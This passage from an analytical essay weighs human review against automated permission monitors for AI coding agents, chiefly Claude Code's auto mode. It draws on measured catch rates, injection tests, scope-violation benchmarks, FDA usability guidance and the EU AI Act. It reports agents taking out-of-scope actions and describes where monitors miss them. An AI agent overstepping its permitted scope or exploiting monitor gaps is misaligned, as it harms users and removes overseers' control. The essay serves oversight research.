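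| Assumed to be reliable | 90% | 0.11 | about 40 |
| As measured in Anthropic's trial | 5.2% | 1.04 | about 380 |

The 90% is invented, but a company might easily assume that figure for a conscientious employee. The 5.2% is measured: Anthropic's testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that its monitor missed. A company that assumed 90% and got 5.2% would have more than nine times as many harmful actions as it expected.

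The measured figure has a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, and the company should plan with the low end. At 2%, 1.08 harmful actions get through each day, which hardly changes the result here. The choice matters more when studies differ in size. If reviewers catch 2 of 10 seeded failures in one company's test and 20 of 100 in another's, both catch 20%, but the intervals start at about 3% and 13%. Planning with the low end lets the second company assume a higher catch rate because its test was larger. It also leaves some room for errors that the interval doesn't cover, such as reviewers being more alert in the test than at work.

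r has to be measured on harmful actions that the monitor missed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60%. Multiplying their miss rates, 20% and 40%, gives a joint miss rate of 8%, which is correct only if their misses are unrelated. If the AI misses everything the person misses, the joint rate is 20% and the AI adds nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a result by Knight and Leveson that even human teams working independently make correlated mistakes, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee that attributes this to inputs that are hard for everyone.

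In Anthropic's trial, multiplying the separately measured rates would have predicted 0.95 remaining harmful actions a day instead of 1.04. The error is small because the testers caught few harmful actions. If better reviewers caught 80% of harmful actions when working alone, but only 30% of those the monitor missed, multiplication would predict 0.22 remaining actions a day when the real number would be 0.77.

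Averaging severity causes a similar problem. Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions would cost $1,000 each and the tenth $100,000, and the safeguards together miss 10% of the $1,000 actions and half of the $100,000 ones. The expected loss is $50,900 a day, but multiplying the average miss rate (14%) by the total possible loss ($109,000) gives only about $15,000. The company therefore has to calculate the expected loss for each kind of harm and add up the results.

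### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind for Claude Code. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, with an automated monitor replacing most approval prompts. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps on those plans. For terminal and VS Code sessions, its documentation for recent versions of Claude Code no longer limits the new default to particular plans. Users can still switch back, and administrators can set a different default.

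Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The trial with 1,053 testers is its strongest evidence, because the testers and the monitor judged the same commands. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without the monitor, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models, so this test provides little evidence of what the monitor contributed.

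The evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which compared sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level it tested. The sessions date from May and June 2026, before the change, and came only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data.

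Riskier work in the manual sessions may account for some of the gap, but the flagging could account for all of it. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of which contain serious harm, so both modes are equally dangerous. If the software flags 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions contain serious harm, the same shares as Anthropic's. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so auto sessions might well attract more flags. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do harm, so the bias could go the other way. The numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode would help to settle this, but Anthropic did not publish them.

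The grading could also favour auto mode, because a model rated how explicitly the user had asked for each action. The typical mistake of Anthropic's monitor is to treat a harmful action as something the user had agreed to. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have classed some of the monitor's misses as requested actions, and those misses would not have counted.

Anthropic also did not compare auto mode with better-designed human review. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes one possible improvement, running a command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver a short report of its effects. In one case, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request. The report showed that a comment had replaced the source code. These reports had a median size of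 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace. The approver in these tests was an AI model, but a report that short would suit a person as well.

Anthropic's evidence therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that its monitor does much better on clearly dangerous commands than people who click through prompts while working on something else. That is a good reason to change the default for users who would otherwise click through the prompts.

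### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Some customers follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when a session involves production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

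This advice is plausible because such reviewers see fewer prompts, know the system and have to live with the consequences. But Anthropic published no catch rate for them. Switching to Manual mode also removes the monitor, so it reduces the risk only if the person does better than the monitor. For commands like those in the trial, that means catching more than 89%. A company can instead stay in auto mode and set an "ask" rule for its production tools, since no permission mode automatically approves tools with such a rule. It should then confirm that the monitor also checks those actions, or the person will again be the only safeguard.

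People also remain involved because Claude Code falls back to manual approval after the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The person is then supervising an agent that has repeatedly proposed actions the monitor flagged as dangerous. A trial with one strange command among routine ones does not test this situation.

### Independent tests of the monitor

The value of m depends heavily on the kind of harmful action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests make the user's goal clear but leave open exactly what the agent may touch. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that it does not check edits to files inside the project, and these edits made up 36.8%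 of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions that the monitor did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 80% and the one in OpenAI's Codex missed 93%. Claude Code's monitor also blocked 37% of the authorised actions, so its d′ was only about 0.2. None of the three monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

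| Test of Claude Code's monitor | Kind of action | Missed | Left from 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Synthetic attacks | 7% | 0.7 |
| Anthropic's trial | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, March | Real cases of overreach | 17% | 1.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 54% | 5.4 |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 81% | 8.1 |

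These results are compatible. The versions differ, and Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their figure does not describe ordinary use. But a company mainly worried about an agent deleting a colleague's files should not use 11% in the formula.

Most of the errors in Yang and colleagues' tests came from unstated rules. Of the three agents' 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets without saying that it may delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the monitors' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the monitors also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

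The sentences were complete and correct because the researchers derived them from the answer key, but users at work will forget some restrictions. Even so, stating the scope lowers both p and m, while a second reviewer lowers only r.

A stronger monitor was less useful. For Codex and Qwen Code, using a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the final stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224. A company that looked only at the catch rate would have bought the stronger model and overlooked the rise in wrongful blocks.

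The tests also suggest where a human reviewer could help. Claude Code's monitor does not see the output of the agent's tools, because Anthropic wants to keep hostile text away from it. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the job's owner appears in the hidden output. Using a common procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that monitors with explicit rules still missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the output and 4% with it. A reviewer who can see the job's owner has information that the monitor lacks, so the reviewer's misses should be less closely related to the monitor's.

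### How regulators treat medical devices

Makers of medical devices already test people and products together before release. The US guidance for this testing is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). It dates from 2016, and according to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the August 2026 revision updated definitions and documentation but left the core process intact.

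In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends a validation test in which participants represent the real users and perform every task where an error could cause serious harm. Participants should use the final design under realistic conditions, and they should not normally be the manufacturer's employees. They should get the same training as real users, followed by a gap before the test because people forget.

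The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. That is enough to expose common design flaws, but not to measure a catch rate. An error that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants, while one that 1% make has only a 14% chance. The FDA therefore asks for an analysis of why each error happened and sets no general pass mark.

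The FDA's rules for dealing with errors would suit AI oversight well. A manufacturer that finds serious errors has to provide data showing that its fix works, and cannot just promise better instructions or more training. Serious errors may remain only if the manufacturer shows that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh them. The FDA also prefers changes to the design over protective measures such as alarms, and both over instructions and training. By the same ranking, removing an agent's access to the customer database is better than training reviewers to notice when it misuses that access.

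The FDA's approach to modified products transfers less well to the oversight of AI agents. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) explains when manufacturers should submit new test data with users, under rules in effect since 1 August. An infusion pump needs a new study if a touchscreen replaces its old display. Software that detects lesions in the gut does not need one if its detection algorithm changes but its interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling stay the same. That exception would be risky for AI agents, because a new model may make different errors and reviewers may be worse at catching them, even if the interface is identical.

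### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it during use. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates.

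Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. An agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

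Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum catch rate and do not require a trial with representative reviewers. Harmonised standards, which spell out how companies can comply, could add such a requirement, but they are unfinished, which the law firm Cobalt gives as one reason for the delay. Under the two articles alone, a company could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to stop the agent and still not know whether the reviewer catches 5% of its harmful actions or 90%.

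### How much credit to give human review

The most cautious position is to assume that human overseers can do only what a test has shown they can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows why a company might be held to this standard. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The outside reviewers objected that Google DeepMind's case relied on human oversight without saying what that oversight would involve in practice. They also rejected comparing AI systems to human employees, because AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can review.

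Crediting only tested reviewers has drawbacks, because testing is expensive and an untested reviewer may still prevent harm. But a company can still employ an untested reviewer as extra protection, and decide whether the agent is acceptable as if the reviewer weren't there.

Other researchers want to redesign the work so that people can oversee it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. They do not test this framework in an experiment. Some redesigns had disappointing results when researchers tested them, including Grunde-McLaughlin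 and colleagues' new interface and the requirement that physicians judge first.

Redesign could also mean choosing an agent that needs less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to be equally reliable, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

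Anthropic holds that automation should replace routine approval. The evidence supports this for prompts that interrupt other work, because the monitor caught far more than human reviewers did and its catch rate did not fall during long sessions. The main objection is that a monitor repeats its mistakes wherever it runs. A distracted reviewer affects one company, but a gap in a widely used monitor affects all its users at once, and an attacker who finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly.

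In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people cannot perform the oversight that many policies expect of them, and that these policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

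The example at the start of this section illustrates Green's concern. Suppose the company's limit is 0.5 harmful actions a day. With the monitor alone, the agent exceeds it, at 1.1 a day. Adding a reviewer lowers the estimate to 0.11 if the company assumes the reviewer is reliable, but only to 1.04 if it uses the reviewer's measured performance. Only the assumption about the reviewer makes the agent acceptable, and the reviewer will probably also be blamed when something goes wrong.

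Green wrote about governments, whose decisions affect people who cannot go elsewhere. Public review would be excessive for a company's billing software, but the company should still first ask whether the agent is acceptable without the reviewer. If it is not, the company needs stronger evidence for the reviewer's contribution than for any other part of its case for deployment.

### A rule for the decision

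A company can put its decision in a short record, written before the agent goes into use. For the company in the example, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than 0.5 harmful actions a day will get past the monitor and the reviewer |
| Evidence | A trial of this agent, monitor and interface, with reviewers like the company's own, using failures that the monitor missed |
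| Threshold | The claim must hold at the cautious end of the reviewers' interval, and separately for each serious kind of harm |
| Conditions of use | The tools, permissions and written scope used in the trial, and no more prompts per reviewer than in the trial |
| Monitoring | Seeded failures, expert checks of selected actions, and a log of incidents and near misses |
| Retesting | A list of changes that end the approval, and an expiry date |

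The company has to set the threshold before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the agent passes. People who would bear the losses should have a say in where the threshold is set. For some harms, such as publishing all customer data, any rate above zero may be too high. The company should then deny the agent the access it would need to cause that harm, since even a very good reviewer will eventually miss something.

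If the agent fails, the formula shows what would have to change. To cut harmful actions from 1.1 a day to 0.5, reviewers would have to catch 55% of what the monitor misses, about five times the upper end of the measured interval. If reviewers are assumed to catch nothing, the monitor would have to miss no more than 5% of harmful actions, or the agent would have to attempt no more than about 4.5 a day instead of 10. Given Yang and colleagues' results, writing down what the agent may touch looks like the easiest change to try first.

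Monitoring after release cannot rely on random checks. If 1.04 harmful actions get through each day and experts examine 200 of each day's 10,000 actions at random, they will find a harmful one about every 48 days. The experts should concentrate on actions that could do serious damage, such as deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. Seeded failures show whether reviewers still catch what they caught in the trial.

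A new trial for every software update is impossible. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.205 in mid-July to 2.1.311 in the version that Yang and colleagues tested for their November paper. The company can rerun a fixed, secret set of failures through the monitor after each update, which needs no participants. It should test people again when:

- a new model runs the agent, even if the interface looks the same
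- the monitor starts missing a different kind of failure, or a clearly larger share
- the prompts, the information shown or the agent's permissions change
- reviewers get substantially more actions to review, or people with different skills take over
- the agent starts a new kind of work
- an incident or the seeded failures suggest that the reviewers' catch rate is below the one in the record
- the expiry date passes.

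The new trial can focus on whatever the change affects, as the FDA allows for modified devices. Until it is finished, the company should do the calculation as if there were no reviewer. If the agent then exceeds the threshold, the company should go back to the tested version or restrict what the agent can do.
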